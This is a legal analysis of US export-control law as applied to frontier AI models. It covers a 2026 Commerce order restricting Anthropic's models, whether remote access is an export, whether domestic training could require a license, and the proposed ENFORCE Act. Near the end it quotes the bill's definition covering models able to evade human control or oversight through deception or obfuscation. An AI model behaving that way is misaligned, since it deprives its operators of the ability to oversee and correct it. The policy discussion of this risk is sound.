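According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on section 4817(b)(1) of the Act and section 744.22(b) of the EAR. Both provisions control items.

Section 4817 requires a process in which Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies identify emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security and that certain other controls do not already cover. The process must include a public comment period. Commerce then controls the export, reexport and in-country transfer of these technologies. It can do this by regulation or through "interim controls", such as informing a person that an export requires a license.

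The other power comes from section 744.22 of the EAR, BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* (2025). Paragraph (b) lets BIS require a license for "specific" exports, reexports or in-country transfers if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach the military intelligence of one of ten countries. It covers any item subject to the EAR, even if BIS has not listed it. BIS reviews the resulting applications with a presumption of denial. Under a literal reading, Anthropic would have had to overcome that presumption to let an ordinary business in Lisbon use Fable 5.

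The table compares these powers with the one BIS has over U.S. persons under section 744.6.

| Power | What may need a license | What Commerce needs | Cited in the letter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act | Export, reexport or in-country transfer of a technology | An interagency process that has identified the technology | Yes |
| Section 744.22(b) of the EAR | Export, reexport or in-country transfer of any item subject to the EAR | An unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence in ten countries | Yes |
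| Section 744.6(c)(1) of the EAR | An activity of a U.S. person, even if no item moves | A possibility that the activity involves support for a listed weapon or military-intelligence body | No |

Some lawyers had expected Commerce to rely on a power closer to the third. Before the letter became public, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* described Commerce's authority to tell companies they need a license for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction.

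If Lutnick had cited section 744.6, Commerce would not have had to prove that access to a model was an export, because the section covers services. But the Act's provision on notices to U.S. persons omits foreign intelligence services, so a letter about them would have been easier to challenge. Commerce would also have had to connect Anthropic's activity to a listed end use or end user, which is easy for an account that seems to belong to Russian military intelligence but much harder for the bakery's account.

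### Whether using a model exports it

Because Lutnick chose item controls, his order depended on an item going to a foreign person. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have been trying to control: the model's weights, its answers, and access to the running model.

Export law fits the weights best, since a company can send them abroad or show them to a foreign employee. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights. They send a question over the internet to a server, which runs the model and returns an answer. A control on the weights alone would have restricted some of Anthropic's staff but almost none of its customers.

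Even for the weights, the legal category is uncertain. Under the EAR, the models would be technology if they were needed to develop, produce or use some item, and Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick did not identify one. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but BIS has used it there since at least 1996, long before models like Fable 5 existed. If an AI model is software instead, section 4817 is a poor fit because it covers only technology, and the deemed-export rule would cover only the source code.

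The main dispute is whether access to a model counts as an export. BIS's past advisory opinions on cloud computing weigh against treating it as one. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that, under a 2016 BIS rule, "theoretical or potential access" to technology does not release it. A release has to reveal something about the technology, and a person chatting with Fable 5 sees neither its weights nor its design. The essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat the chat as a release.

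The government would probably respond by citing distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of copying its models' abilities this way. If someone can reproduce much of a model from enough of its answers, Commerce could argue that access gradually transfers the technology.

The Harvard essay answers with an analogy to ordinary programs. A skilled person can, with much work, reconstruct source code from object code, yet BIS does not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The analogy is a good answer for a foreign student in Boston but less helpful for a customer in Berlin, because sending object code out of the country is an ordinary export. A stronger argument for the Berlin customer is that the model stays on the server and only its answers are sent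 abroad.

Commerce could also try to control the answers themselves, which the customer clearly receives. Rozenshtein suggests that an answer might count as technology if it contains information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as certain tools for cyberattacks. This theory would justify requiring a license only for dangerous answers, but Lutnick required one for the whole model, including its help with recipes and tax forms. He would have had to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, and the company and the government disagreed about whether they could.

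Rozenshtein called the government's legal framework "facially plausible" but doubted that remote use is an export. He was writing on June 15, before the text of the letter was public. Mayer Brown, writing two weeks later, considered BIS's position novel. Both cite the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, as a sign that BIS lacked the power to control remote access. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote computing also suggests this, because it still controlled chips rather than a customer's access.

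Two possible exemptions are less clear. The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the EAR's exclusion for published software. That argument seems weak because the company lets people use the models but keeps the weights secret. The essay also treats the exemption for "informational materials" in section 1702(b) of the emergency-powers statute as a limit that the EAR lack. However, section 4817 bars Commerce from using it to control the export of technology described in section 1702(b). If a model or its answers are informational materials, the exemption could defeat one of Lutnick's two legal grounds.

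### Ten countries and a worldwide order

Lutnick required a license for exports "to any destination worldwide" (NewsTimes, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). Yet section 744.22 protects against the military intelligence of only ten countries. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using it against every foreign person regardless of country or end use. The 2022 letter to Nvidia covered only China and Russia.

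The government could reply that the rule is meant to prevent diversion, and that it covers the ten countries' military-intelligence bodies "wherever located". A Russian military-intelligence officer can open an account under a false name through a server in Paris, and if Anthropic cannot tell who its customers are, blocking accounts in Russia would not reliably keep him out. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the government some factual basis for seeing a risk.

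This reply is strongest for anonymous accounts. It hardly explains why Anthropic needed a license for a foreign employee it had already vetted, or for the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body that was testing the models when it lost access. The same reasoning would also let BIS require a license for worldwide sales of any online product that a spy might find useful, so the word "specific" and the list of countries would mean little.

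Section 4817 is a better basis for a worldwide order because it has no such list, but it requires an interagency process to identify the technology to be controlled. On the most natural reading, that identification must come before any interim control. Congress listed interim controls among the ways to control technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and subsection (a) requires both the interagency process and public comments. The government could still argue that an interim control would be pointless if Commerce first had to wait for the comments.

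Four members of the House raised this in a June 18 letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process before it treated the models as an emerging technology. They cited the wrong paragraph, section 4817(b)(2)(B), but that paragraph creates a different problem for Lutnick because it requires Commerce to consider restricted countries, end uses and end users when it sets the level of control, and he set the same level for the whole world.

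### Kessler's testimony and the Legion lawsuit

In July, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and that none was required, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications, but BIS does not need their formal approval to send an is-informed letter.

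That answer is reasonable for section 744.22(b), which simply allows BIS to inform an exporter, but poor for section 4817, which requires agencies to identify the technology together. Unless they had done so earlier, section 744.22(b) had to support the whole order, including its application to people with no connection to the ten countries.

Kessler also denied that Commerce had acted on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. He said the department had evaluated the risks of spreading the model, and that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation does such assessments. Anthropic says that researchers from the same center tested its old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The government has not published an assessment that would explain why the two accounts differ.

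An Anthropic customer had meanwhile sued to have the order set aside. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, depended on Anthropic's models and had some Canadian developers working from Canada. It filed the suit on June 23 in the federal district court in Washington (No. 1:26-cv-02225), according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports the company's claim that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions, allow.

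Legion dropped the case after Commerce lifted the controls, according to a notice from its law firm, Spencer Fane (*Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). The court therefore never ruled on whether access is an export or whether Lutnick had followed section 4817, and it might not have done so anyway, because the Act limits judicial review. Anthropic, which was not a party, chose to negotiate instead of suing, as the law firm HSF Kramer observes, and that got the models back within three weeks.

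### Whether an order could stop training in the same way

The letter restricted use of the models by "foreign persons", not by Americans. That term is narrower than the "foreign national" in Anthropic's announcement because it excludes permanent residents. Anthropic could therefore have lawfully kept serving citizens and permanent residents in the United States. The American organizations that regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26 had never needed a license for their American staff.

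Those users lost access only because Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality at short notice. HSF Kramer noticed that the company changed its privacy policy during the dispute so that it could collect data on citizenship and nationality. With that data and more time to prepare, Anthropic might be able to respond to a second order by blocking only foreign persons.

The letter also did not stop Anthropic from training AI. Both powers Lutnick cited concern items that go abroad or to foreign persons, so American employees could continue to improve Fable 5 or train its successor in the United States. During the 18 days, Anthropic trained the new filter, which is itself a small AI system.

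The reason the shutdown spread to Americans does not apply directly to training, because a company training a model for itself has no customers to sort into U.S. and foreign persons. It must already check its employees' right to work in the United States, so it could quickly reassign any foreign persons among them if Commerce restricted who may see the weights.

Such a control could still slow the work considerably. Rozenshtein warns that it might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worries the government, and over time make it hard for American companies to recruit foreign talent. If only a few people understand how to keep a training run stable and most of them are foreign, the run might have to pause until the company hires or retrains staff.

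The government could also put pressure on training indirectly. Sales of finished models help pay for the next ones, so a long ban on foreign customers would leave a developer with less money for chips. Officials can also use the possibility of such a ban in negotiations. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate voluntarily, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". OpenAI had already cooperated in June by limiting the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

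A developer in that position might agree to delay a training run to avoid losing its foreign customers, even if Commerce had no power to order it. Anthropic does not appear to have made such a bargain. The commitments it published on June 30 cover early access for government testers, information about misuse, joint research and common industry standards. None of them limits what it may train.

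## Whether the text reaches training at home with no foreign recipient

The June letter left training alone because both of its legal grounds control the movement of items, and a company that trains a model for itself moves nothing to anyone. To limit domestic training directly, BIS would have to use the U.S.-persons control. The argument that it may do so has five steps:

1. The control binds U.S. persons inside the United States as well as abroad.
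2. The prohibition on supporting chemical and biological weapons applies worldwide, and the world includes the United States.
3. Training a model that makes such weapons easier to build "may support" their development.
4. The developer knows this, because it has reported the danger in its own safety documents.
5. BIS may therefore inform the developer that it needs a license to train the model.

The first step is sound and the second is arguable. The third is the weakest because it equates a model's general capability with help for someone's weapons project.

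### Americans at home

The Act covers the activities of U.S. persons "wherever located", and BIS defines a U.S. person to include anyone in the United States. The rule therefore applies to a consultant in Virginia who knowingly helps a foreign missile factory, just as it would to an American consultant doing so in Dubai.

Weinstein and Wolf (2023) make the most direct published statement on the other side in *For Export Controls on AI, Don't Forget the "Catch-All" Basics*, written for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. They list activities that U.S. export controls "do not or could not apply to", including those that occur "completely within the United States when no foreign persons are involved."

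The article gives no reasons for this limit, which is hard to reconcile with another passage. According to that passage, a U.S. person who used an AI model to develop a novel biological weapon "anywhere in the world" would already violate section 744.6. If that includes an American working alone in the United States, the control covers some purely domestic conduct.

In *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) take the opposite view. They read the prohibition as covering services that may assist biological weapons "whether in the United States or anywhere else in the world." They don't defend this reading at length either, since their subject is the safety testing of AI models.

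Nobody disputes that the control can bind a person in California who helps a weapons program in Syria. The disagreement is about where the weapon has to be for the control to apply.

### Whether "worldwide" includes the United States

The argument that the controls reach activity inside the United States rests mostly on the text. In section 4812, *Authority of the President*, Congress applied the word "foreign" to maritime nuclear projects and to military, security and intelligence services, but not to chemical or biological weapons. BIS then prohibited support for such weapons "in or by any country or destination worldwide". For missiles and chemical precursor plants, it used country lists that omit the United States, so it knew how to write a narrower rule.

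But "destination" is a shipping term, and export officials use the same phrase where it can only mean foreign places. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic required a license for exports "to any destination worldwide", and an export's destination is always a foreign country. BIS may have meant every foreign country, with no exemption for allies.

The neighboring nuclear prohibition is evidence against the literal reading. It covers nuclear explosive devices "in or by any country" outside a list of exempt countries, and the United States is not on that list. If "any country" includes the United States, a physicist who maintains American warheads at Los Alamos needs a license from Commerce, and BIS would have to refuse it because her work makes a material contribution to a nuclear explosive device. Since nobody applies the rule this way, "country" probably means a foreign country.

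A defender of the literal reading could reply that paragraph (a) of section 744.6 already leaves the physicist's work to the Energy Department, because it excludes activities for which another department has "a license requirement or general prohibition". But the Energy Department rules it cites, "Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities", don't govern work on American warheads, and the department pays for the physicist's work rather than licensing it.

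The Atomic Energy Act supports the reply somewhat, because it generally forbids people to make atomic weapons outside the government's program, which one could call a general prohibition. The exception Congress wrote into the Export Control Reform Act fits better still, since it covers work that another department's law authorizes. The literal reading therefore causes less trouble in the statute than in BIS's rule.

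BIS's exemptions also suggest that it was thinking of foreign weapons. The eCFR text exempts U.S. government employees and contractors who support a foreign military-intelligence body as part of an authorized program, but has no such exemption from the four weapons prohibitions. If BIS had thought the nuclear prohibition covered American warheads, it would have exempted the people who build them.

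The argument from absurdity is weaker for biological weapons than for nuclear weapons. The United States has renounced biological weapons, so a worldwide prohibition that included American soil would apply only to private wrongdoers and not to any lawful government program. That result would not be absurd. Still, lawyers usually give the same word the same meaning in neighboring paragraphs.

Even if the controls applied only to activities with a foreign recipient, other laws would still restrict domestic work on biological and chemical weapons. Bullock and colleagues write that the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act prohibits knowing attempts to develop, produce or possess biological agents for use as weapons, and that a similar law on chemical weapons prohibits knowing assistance. They thought the government was unlikely to use either law to license the creation of AI models.

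The foreign-only reading seems somewhat better, but a court could reasonably choose the other. BIS could also avoid that question by arguing that a model trained in California might help a biological weapons program abroad. It would then have to explain how the model could help that program if the developer gives it to nobody.

### A capability is not a weapons project

Under either reading, training must be an activity that may support the development of a weapon. BIS's best evidence that training qualifies is its own treatment of chip factories. In 2022, it linked an engineer's repair of a machine to a Chinese nuclear weapon through a chain of four steps. A model that can guide a beginner through growing a dangerous virus seems closer to a weapon than an etching machine does.

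The chip rule, however, concerned China, which has nuclear weapons and missile programs, so BIS only had to argue that the chips might reach them. If a model is trained in the United States and stays on its developer's servers, BIS would have to suppose both a weapons project and a way for the model to reach it.

Congress gave the president power over activities "relating to specific" weapons, and BIS prohibits support for the design, development or production of those weapons. Both phrases suggest that somebody is designing or making such a weapon, or at least plans to. Model weights in an Iowa data center don't help anyone do that until a weapons maker can use them.

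BIS could reply that the words "may support" refer to the future, and that a control on design has to apply before a weapon exists. It could add that some government or terrorist group is almost certainly interested in biological weapons, even if nobody can name it. This reply would be much stronger if U.S. intelligence had found a particular group planning to use a particular company's model, because BIS could then identify a project.

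Without such a group, the argument is too broad, because it would also cover a microbiology textbook, a machine that makes DNA and a university's doctoral program, all of which could help an unknown future poisoner. BIS might limit itself to models that give much more help than these, just as it limited the chip notice to advanced factories. That would be sensible, but the Act sets no threshold for how much a general tool must help before its maker needs a license.

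Training is also several steps removed from harm. After training, the developer has to release the model, offer access to it or lose control of it. A user then has to get past any safeguards, follow the model's advice and succeed in a laboratory. When the government acted in June, it also placed the danger after training. According to S&P Global, Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on "the risks of the dissemination of the model".

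Keeping a model in-house does not remove all of these risks. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* warns that internal models may be more capable than public ones and may lack their guardrails. A laboratory employee could therefore get more help with a weapon than any customer could. The employee's project would then be the listed end use, and the control would apply to her and to colleagues who knowingly helped her. But BIS would have no obvious reason to treat everyone else's work on the model as support.

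BIS's definition of support is also hard to apply to a company that trains a model for itself. Apart from three kinds of dealing in foreign items, the definition covers "performing any contract, service, or employment". The company is not performing a service for anyone. The definition better fits its engineers, who are performing employment, and its cloud supplier, which is performing a contract.

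This doesn't defeat BIS's case, because the developer also performs contracts, such as those with its suppliers. The statute is also broader than BIS's definition, since section 4813 of the U.S. Code (*Additional authorities*) covers "other activities that may support" a weapon. But BIS tied its power to send letters to its own narrower definition, and it would have to amend the rule to go further.

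### What developers know about the danger

Developers have written a good deal about how their models might help with biological weapons. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed between June and August 2025 that their advanced models often showed more biological expertise than human experts. Bloomfield and colleagues thought the models had probably not yet acquired the critical skills for making weapons.

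Developers usually make such disclosures in a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks published at release. In the 2025 card for GPT-5, OpenAI treated the model's reasoning version as "High" in biological and chemical capability, which it defined as being able to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this and had chosen the rating as a precaution.

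Some of the statements were stronger by mid-2026. Anthropic uses the label CB-1 for models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons, according to *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary of its policy. In the June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the underlying model as having CB-1 capabilities. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

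Other models released around that time got similar ratings. In July, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three GPT-5.6 models High, including the cheapest. But Anthropic thought the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 gave limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, though it was uncertain about this.

These documents are good evidence that a developer knows what its model can do, but much weaker evidence that it knows its work may assist a listed end use, as section 744.6 requires. Anthropic's sentence about Mythos 5 describes the model with its safeguards removed and names no actual threat actor. A car maker knows that criminals use fast cars to escape, but it does not therefore know that a particular car will go to a bank robber.

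A developer usually finishes the relevant tests after most of the training, so the card for Mythos 5 can't show what Anthropic knew when it began to train that model. The card is still relevant to the next model, because a developer that has rated one model CB-1 can expect a larger successor to be at least as capable.

The argument could also make some past training illegal. The prohibition on supporting biological weapons applies without any letter if the person has knowledge. So if training a capable model counts as support, and a system card proves knowledge, a developer that rated one model CB-1 and then trained a stronger one without a license has already broken the law. Its engineers could face prison if they acted willfully. There is no sign that BIS believes this, and its silence while developers kept publishing system cards is some evidence against the reading.

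Using the cards as evidence would also discourage companies from testing their models. Bloomfield and colleagues consider a researcher who gets a model to describe steps toward modifying a pathogen for weapons, as a test of its abilities. They think she has not violated the U.S.-persons control, because creating or testing AI for evaluation is "fundamentally different" from developing a weapon, but they found the rule unclear enough to ask BIS to confirm this. They report that in October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for general permission to test models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without individual licenses.

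BIS could avoid the dispute about knowledge by sending a letter, because it would then need to find only that training "could involve" support. But it would still have to identify an end use on its list and connect the training to it.

The list would be a particular problem if BIS were worried about hacking, because Congress did not put cyber weapons on it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. That sounds more alarming than a High rating in biology, but BIS would still have to argue that the model could help a listed foreign intelligence body, or help someone attack a system in a way that supports a listed weapon.

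### What legal scholars have said

No published analysis appears to directly address whether section 744.6 covers an American developer that trains a model at home for its own use. Bullock and colleagues come close, since they think the EAR could in theory be a basis for licensing the creation of AI. But their examples concern publishing a model or giving others access to it, and the main legal problem they discuss is freedom of speech.

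*AI Foundation Models and National Security* (Massey 2025) treats the Act as one of several tools for controlling foreign access to models. A 2026 Lawfare article discusses whether the president could require developers to submit their models for vetting. Its preliminary shortlist of national security powers consists of the Defense Production Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934, and does not include the Export Control Reform Act. Rozenshtein thinks Congress would have to create any licensing system for frontier models.

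Bloomfield and colleagues therefore provide the best support for BIS's position on geography, but their view of evaluations counts against treating AI work as weapons work. Their reasoning does not settle the question for ordinary commercial training, because it relies partly on the good faith of people trying to prevent misuse. A company training a model for profit can't claim quite the same purpose, though it isn't trying to make a weapon either.

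### Theft, copying and open release

BIS might have a stronger argument that training supports foreign military intelligence. Section 744.6 prohibits support for the military-intelligence bodies of ten countries, and several of those bodies have strong reasons to want the best American models. A developer may know there is a high probability that they will try to steal its weights.

But in ordinary English, a bank that fills its vault is not supporting robbers or performing a service for them, even if it knows that robbers exist. BIS would also have a weaker case under the statute than under its own rule. The rule allows letters about military-intelligence bodies, but the statute's licensing subsection, section 4813(d), does not list foreign intelligence services. In section 4812(b)(5), Congress also directed the president to protect technology by prohibiting unauthorized transfers to foreign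 persons, which points to controls on transferring the weights rather than on creating them.

Distillation, or copying a model through its answers, is even less connected to training, because outsiders cannot query a model that the company keeps internal. If the company later gives customers access, the government can try to regulate that access, although it may need a new law.

Open release is the strongest of these routes, because the developer chooses to put the weights where anyone, including a foreign weapons laboratory, can download them. Item controls generally don't cover published software. Weinstein and Wolf argue that the U.S.-persons control applies even to open-source software, because it regulates what a person does, not the information itself. But in 2024 BIS said its longstanding policy was to exclude published material from these controls too.

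Even a valid control on open release would not have to restrict training. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) suggested narrow export controls for open models that could help people bring back extinct viruses or create new ones capable of starting a pandemic. A developer could train such a model and still comply by keeping the weights private.

As a last resort, BIS could invoke the necessary-action clause. It could reason that it has a duty to keep dangerous technology from foreign adversaries, that nobody can secure model weights against a determined state, and that it must therefore stop developers from creating the most dangerous weights.

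This is a very broad reading of "necessary". Commerce would have to explain why better security or a control on access would not be enough. It would also have to reconcile a ban on training with section 4812(b)(4), which directs the president to maintain U.S. leadership in science and technology. By the same reasoning, Commerce could forbid Americans to invent anything that a foreign spy might steal, which would extend an export law to domestic research.

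The Act better supports a request for information. Section 4813(a)(8) requires Commerce to obtain from U.S. persons the information it needs to carry out the Act, though it does not authorize a license requirement. BIS could probably use the provision to ask a developer how it secures its weights and which foreign persons can see them, because the answers bear on exports.

### Five cases

The table applies these arguments to five models that American companies train in the United States.

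| Model | Possible link to a listed end use | License needed for the training? |
|---|---|---|
| General model kept in-house | Its general abilities | No, on the better reading |
| Biology model with measured weapons uplift | Evidence that it could help someone make a weapon | Not automatically, but BIS could try a letter |
| Model intended for open release | Foreign weapons programs could download it | Doubtful, though a control on the release is easier to defend |
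| Model built for the Pentagon | American weapons, if any | No |
| New model from a developer whose earlier weights were stolen | A foreign military-intelligence body that has the old weights | No, unless the thieves still have access |

Suppose a company trains the general model to help its own programmers, with no customer and no weapons purpose. BIS could point only to what the model might do for someone who cannot use it. The company might still have duties toward its foreign staff, because some of the model's answers could contain controlled technology. Just Security recommends a technology control plan for this that includes screening personnel and logging how they use the model. Such a plan restricts who uses the model and for what, but the training can continue.

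The biology model is the best case for a letter. Suppose a start-up trains it on viral genomes to design vaccines, and outside testers find that it also halves the time a graduate student needs to plan production of a deadly virus. BIS could describe the danger precisely without restricting the rest of the AI industry. The start-up would answer that vaccines are its only purpose and that no weapons maker has the model. The outcome would depend on whether "could involve" allows BIS to act on a measured capability when it knows of no weapons project.

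If one of the start-up's scientists used the model to make a weapon for a foreign group, she would clearly be supporting a listed end use. So would colleagues who knew what she was doing and kept improving the model for her.

The developer of the model intended for open release has no particular recipient in mind but plans to have millions, many of them foreign. This is the closest of the five to training for a foreign customer. If the developer had publicly promised to release the weights whatever its tests showed, BIS could argue that training was already a step in delivering them to weapons programs. If it planned to test the model before deciding, training would not commit it to a release, and a letter about the release would be enough to address the danger.

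Reading "any country" literally also causes problems for the Pentagon model. A model that plans the Army's deliveries has no link to the list, because the U.S. military is not a foreign one. But if the model helped design American nuclear warheads and "any country" included the United States, the contractor might need a license that BIS would have to refuse. The exemption for government contractors does not extend to the nuclear prohibition. The contractor could rely on the Act's exception for work that another department authorizes, but it is simpler to conclude that BIS never meant to cover American weapons.

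In the last case, foreign spies have already copied a developer's weights, and the developer is now training a new model. The theft makes the risk of a second theft much less speculative. But training the new model does not help the people who hold the old model, and the obvious remedy is to secure the building and the network.

The answer could change if the developer knew that the spies were still inside its network and copying each new version as it was saved. Engineers who kept training the model would then know that their work may benefit a foreign military-intelligence body, which is close to what the regulation describes. BIS would have a reasonable argument for telling them to stop until they had removed the spies. But in that case the training would have a foreign recipient, even though the developer didn't choose it.

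### What a letter to a laboratory would have to contain

Suppose BIS decided to test its power on a model with a high biological rating. The operative part of its letter might read like this:

> You must obtain a license before you train any successor to Model X. This work could involve support for the development of biological weapons, as described in section 744.6(b)(3) of the Export Administration Regulations.

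The letter would need to describe the activity clearly enough that the company knows what to stop. "Any successor" is vague, since it could cover a small correction to the existing model. BIS could instead set a limit on computing power or name a type of training data, such as laboratory protocols for growing viruses.

The hardest part of the letter to write would be the reason for it. BIS could cite the company's own system card to show what the model can do, but it would also want to identify whose weapon the training could support. The sample letter doesn't identify anyone, which makes it easy to challenge. A better letter would name a foreign program or group and explain how the model might reach it, even if only in a classified annex.

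A letter to the company would bind it, so it could not lawfully direct its staff to continue. Individual engineers are also U.S. persons, including foreign nationals working in the United States. BIS may not have informed them personally, but the EAR separately prohibit aiding a violation, so an engineer who had read the letter would be unwise to restart the run. A cloud supplier that knew of the letter would face the same risk. To remove any doubt, BIS could send the supplier its own letter, and without the supplier's chips the run would probably end.

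The company might consider moving the work to an office abroad. A foreign branch of an American company is a U.S. person, and Weinstein and Wolf note that the control also affects foreigners abroad who act on behalf of a U.S. person. The control would be harder to apply to a separately incorporated subsidiary that had no American staff and acted independently. BIS could then rely on its item controls over the chips, software and data that the subsidiary would need. A letter meant to keep a dangerous model out of foreign hands could therefore encourage the company to build it abroad.

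If the company applied for a license, BIS would have limited discretion. It must deny an application if the support "would make a material contribution" to biological weapons, and no license exceptions apply. The more convincingly BIS shows that the next model would help weapons makers, the closer it comes to a finding that requires it to refuse the license. If it concludes that the help would be trivial, it can grant the license, but the company will question why it needed one.

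"Could involve" is a much lower standard than "would make a material contribution", so BIS might require a license while it was still uncertain, then grant one after the company had removed dangerous data and strengthened its security. To grant it, BIS would have to find that these measures made any contribution to weapons immaterial. It could not approve a material contribution on the ground that the model's value for medicine outweighed it.

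The Act also gives BIS no obvious way to set a limit and adjust it over time. Congress expressly mentioned conditions on licenses for exports, reexports and in-country transfers, but did not mention them in the subsection on other activities. BIS could try to attach conditions anyway, or change the limit by sending a new letter. If it considered a model truly dangerous, though, its only option under the rule would be to refuse a license.

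Even a successful application would take time. Bloomfield and colleagues estimate that a first export license from BIS can take a month or more. A frontier training run may last only a few months, so thousands of expensive chips could sit idle, or go to other work, while the company waited.

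## Bills that would have added AI to the list of controlled activities

Under the present Act, BIS would have to connect a training run to a listed weapon, project or foreign service before it could require a license for the work. The *ENFORCE Act* (2024), H.R. 8315, which four members of the House introduced in May 2024, would have removed this obstacle by making certain AI systems a separate category. The bill never became law. It is still the closest Congress has come to writing a power over AI development into export law, and a developer resisting BIS could cite it as evidence that no such power exists today.

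### What the ENFORCE Act would have changed

The bill defined an AI system as any software or hardware implementation of AI, including model weights. A system was "covered" if it performed well at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security and foreign policy. The bill gave three examples:

- substantially lowering the barrier to making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
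- enabling offensive cyber operations by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

The last example, unlike the other two, does not require a malicious user. A model that deceives the people running it could be dangerous even if its developer never gave it to anyone.

The definition covered models with these abilities even if they had safeguards. It also included systems that someone could foreseeably modify to have these abilities, and systems that could reasonably be expected to have them because they resembled models that had unexpectedly developed them. A company planning a larger version of a dangerous model might therefore have been developing a covered system before it ran any tests. Commerce would have had a year to replace this interim definition with its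 own, after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments.

The bill would have added a sentence to section 4812(a) allowing the president to control U.S. persons' activities "relating to specific covered artificial intelligence systems", wherever those persons were. The same sentence would also have covered emerging and foundational technologies that the government had identified as essential to national security. A matching addition to section 4813(d) would have let the president require a license for activities that "may support the design, development, production" or use of a covered system.

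Neither addition mentions a foreign country, customer or recipient. Suppose a company in Texas trains a model for its own programmers and expects that it could break into many kinds of computer networks. Writing the training code supports the development of a covered system, so the wording alone would have let the president require a license for that work. BIS would not have had to identify a foreign hacker or explain how the model might reach one, because the AI system itself would have been the listed item.

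BIS could probably have imposed the license requirement by letter, since section 4813(e) allows notices about the types of support described in subsection (d), where the bill placed its license clause. BIS would also have had more discretion over applications than it has now, because the Act's mandatory denial rule applies only to the five items in section 4813(d)(2), and the bill put AI systems in a separate paragraph. If the rule had applied to them, BIS could have granted almost no licenses to train a covered system.

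### Signs of a foreign focus

The bill's full name was the Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports Act, and its stated purpose was to prevent "foreign adversaries" from exploiting American AI. A judge may use a statute's title to resolve doubt about its meaning, but not to override clear text.

The policy clause would have been a more serious limit. The president could have used the new power only to carry out the first ten paragraphs of the Act's statement of policy, which mostly concern exports and other countries. The Texas company could have argued that a license for work with no foreign recipient had nothing to do with that policy. BIS could have answered that a foreign government might steal the model, or cited the passage on serious disruption of critical infrastructure, which applies even without a foreign attacker. With a specific explanation of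 that kind, BIS would have had a reasonable case for requiring licenses for domestic training, much better than the one it has under the present list.

The sponsors seem to have had in mind American companies working with Chinese organizations, rather than an American laboratory working alone. A summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee gave the example of requiring leading American laboratories to carry out security checks before working with laboratories linked to the Chinese military. Michael McCaul, the committee's Republican chairman and the bill's lead sponsor, said it would let BIS restrict American companies from working with the Chinese Communist Party, according to the committee's *Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support* (2024).

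In *The ENFORCE Act*, an analysis for the law firm Snell & Wilmer, Johnson, Galan and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the bill did not target any particular country. They also warned companies that even "completely domestic transactions" could have effects in China. Their warning was about where technology might go after such a transaction, and they did not discuss training that stays in the United States.

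### The case for the bill and the industry's objections

According to the committee's summary, BIS lacked "clear legal authority" over transfers of AI systems, so an American company could sell its most powerful system to China without applying for a license. The committee also claimed that Americans could work in Chinese laboratories on AI capable of advancing biological weapons, with "no way for BIS to respond".

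Both claims were overstated. An American who knowingly supports a foreign biological weapons program already violates section 744.6, and exporters already need a license for an unlisted item if they know it will go into a missile program. BIS did lack a clear way to stop an American who knew of no weapons project or military-intelligence customer from helping a Chinese laboratory build a general-purpose model with dangerous abilities.

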